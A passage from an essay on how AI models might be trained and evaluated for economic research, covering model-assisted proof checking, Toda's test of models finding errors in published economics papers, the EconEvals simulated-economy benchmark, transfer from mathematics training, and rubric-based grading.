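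- Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a careful proof alone, with instructions to leave no gaps and to label anything it had not proved.
- Claude proposed results, a second model from OpenAI tried to refute them, and simulations tested the formulas with random numbers. Koren then decided which objections were sound.
- Several agents divided the work among themselves, and a reviewer had to approve each part before it counted as finished.

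The two models caught three false claims of their own. One was that the payments in the scheme would balance, and the second model showed that they couldn't. In the larger project, the reviewer rejected a whole line of work because the proposed scheme rewarded teachers at least as well for reporting the same grade every time as for reporting honestly. The proof that Claude wrote alone looked the most finished but had received the least checking. This was one person working on one problem, so it shows only that these things can happen. The second model also raised many false alarms, and someone who knew the mathematics had to sort them from the real errors.

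In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested whether models can find errors that human reviewers missed. He used four published papers, each with a flaw he had helped identify or correct. The best known is a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, and the correction appeared only in May 2026. For each paper, Toda asked the models whether a named result was correct and gave hints if they missed the flaw. The table summarises their first answers.

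| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof | Called the result correct, but raised other gaps |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Accepted the proof | Accepted the logic, but noted an unjustified step | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof | Found gaps in the proof |

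Tirole argued that as one quantity in his model shrinks to zero, the interest rate must settle at a particular level. That doesn't follow, because the interest rate could instead grow without limit while the economy's capital disappears. ChatGPT Pro identified the problem only after Toda asked why that step was true. With more prompting, it built a counterexample and proved that it worked. Claude and Gemini needed several challenges and never produced a valid counterexample.

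Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That is right for Tirole's paper, but it understates what ChatGPT Pro did on two of the others, where it found the error once Toda named the proposition. Naming the proposition is still a valuable hint, since a reviewer with a new paper doesn't know which one to doubt. On the paper by Miao and Wang, Toda's question already contained much of the objection.

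Recall may also explain some of the successes, because the corrections to the other three papers were already public. For Tirole's paper, Toda switched off ChatGPT's web search and its memory of earlier chats, and ChatGPT's counterexample differed from the published one. But a draft of the correction had been online since July 2025, so even this case doesn't fully rule out recall.

Toda thinks a competent economist working with a leading model would already do better than a typical reviewer. He has a low opinion of typical reviewers, partly because ten people assessed one of the flawed papers for various journals and he believes none of them read the proofs. A laboratory that pays economists to check theoretical answers could reasonably have them work with a leading model.

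A proof assistant such as Lean would have been more reliable for Tirole's argument, since it would not have accepted the false step. It would help less with the dispute over Miao and Wang's model. They say that the model produces "rational bubbles" in share prices, while Toda and a co-author say that it doesn't under the standard definition of a bubble. Lean could verify a theorem that uses either definition, but economists would still have to decide which one should define a bubble. Someone also has to confirm that a formal statement means what the economist intended, because the program checks only the formal version.

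The same limit applies to assumptions. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), another project in Lean, presents its theorems as correct "under the stated assumptions". Lean could verify a proof that a minimum wage can raise employment in a town with one employer, and another that it reduces employment where many companies compete for workers. A model that wrote both proofs would earn the full reward for each without learning which result applies to a real city.

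### Economies with written rules

The designer of a simulated economy writes its rules, and so can calculate the best decision and score every other decision against it. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in three such environments, in which the model buys equipment within a budget, assigns workers to tasks, or sets prices while demand changes. The model isn't given the formula behind the results, but it has 100 turns to try a decision, see the result, take notes and try again.

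The table shows scores at the easiest and hardest levels, where 100 is the best possible result.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying, basic | 72.8 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Buying, hard | 54.6 | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| Scheduling, basic | 100 | 63.5 | 37.4 |
| Scheduling, hard | 36.3 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| Pricing, basic | 83.2 | 68.8 | 76.1 |
| Pricing, hard | 58.7 | 39.1 | 46.7 |

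These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. Fish and colleagues built the environments for testing, not training, but the environments have nearly everything that makes code easy to train on. A computer can generate as many new problems as a developer wants, score each attempt immediately, give partial credit and start again from the same point.

What the model learns depends on the rules. Suppose two designers each build a town where the model sets the minimum wage and tries to keep employment high. The first town has a single employer, and the second has many competing ones. Raising the wage slightly above the going rate earns a reward in the first town and a penalty in the second. A model trained in only one town will learn that designer's theory of the labour market, just as a model trained on an economist's rubric learns that economist's priorities.

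Training in both towns would be better, because the model would have to work out which kind of town it was in. It could do that by changing the wage many times and watching employment, as the models did with prices in *EconEvals*. That is a useful way to learn about a business that can change its prices every week, but a real city can't try 100 minimum wages under the same conditions, so the skill would carry over poorly to the question economists argue about.

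Fish and colleagues recognise that some economic decisions have no best answer even when the rules are known. They call their tests of these decisions "litmus tests", and a higher score doesn't mean a better model. In one, the model assigns tasks to workers and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay, with no instruction about which matters more. It scores 0 if it puts equality first and 1 if it puts revenue first. GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.16. Both models could pursue either goal well when asked to, so their scores seem to reflect a preference rather than a lack of skill. To turn this test into a training reward, a developer would have to decide how much equality matters relative to revenue.

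### Practice on mathematics and code

Economists use mathematics and write code, and both have good checks. If practising on them makes a model better at reasoning in general, the model should also get somewhat better at economics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this kind of transfer with one base model, Qwen3-14B, and one set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

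| Test | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

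The two copies became almost equally good at competition mathematics, but the one that imitated solutions got much worse at several other things. The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, though only slightly at answering medical questions and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared more than 20 existing models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings and word choice less than imitation did, which may be why it did less harm to the model's other abilities.

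Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The base model had no post-training, so it may have known some answers but not given them in the form the test required. Any practice at answering questions could help with that. Longer reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at some tasks, as the fall in Olmo 3's chat score suggested.

Huan and colleagues included no test of economics, and most of their tests have an answer key. The results therefore support transfer to the parts of economics that are already fairly easy to check. A model that is better at mathematics should make fewer mistakes when it calculates the effect of a tax. One that is better at programming should prepare data more carefully, but neither skill is enough to choose the best city for a comparison.

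Developers can also combine checks with judgement, as Vanguard's researchers did when they added an expert rubric to an automatic search score. Turtel and colleagues did something similar with forecasts. In their larger training run, a grader deducted points for gibberish and for a missing explanation, and could add points for a good one. They mainly wanted to keep training stable, and with these additions the model wrote less nonsense and gave fewer extreme forecasts than with the standard method.

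Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that grade each step of a model's reasoning, partly to catch correct answers reached through faulty logic. Such a rubric could require the model to state how many restaurant jobs the city would have had without the wage rise, and could penalise an explanation that contradicts itself or ignores the news the model has read. But the two economists who made the same forecast for different reasons could both meet these requirements. To give one of them a higher reward, whoever writes the rubric would have to decide whether the wage rise or the weak economy caused the fall in employment.
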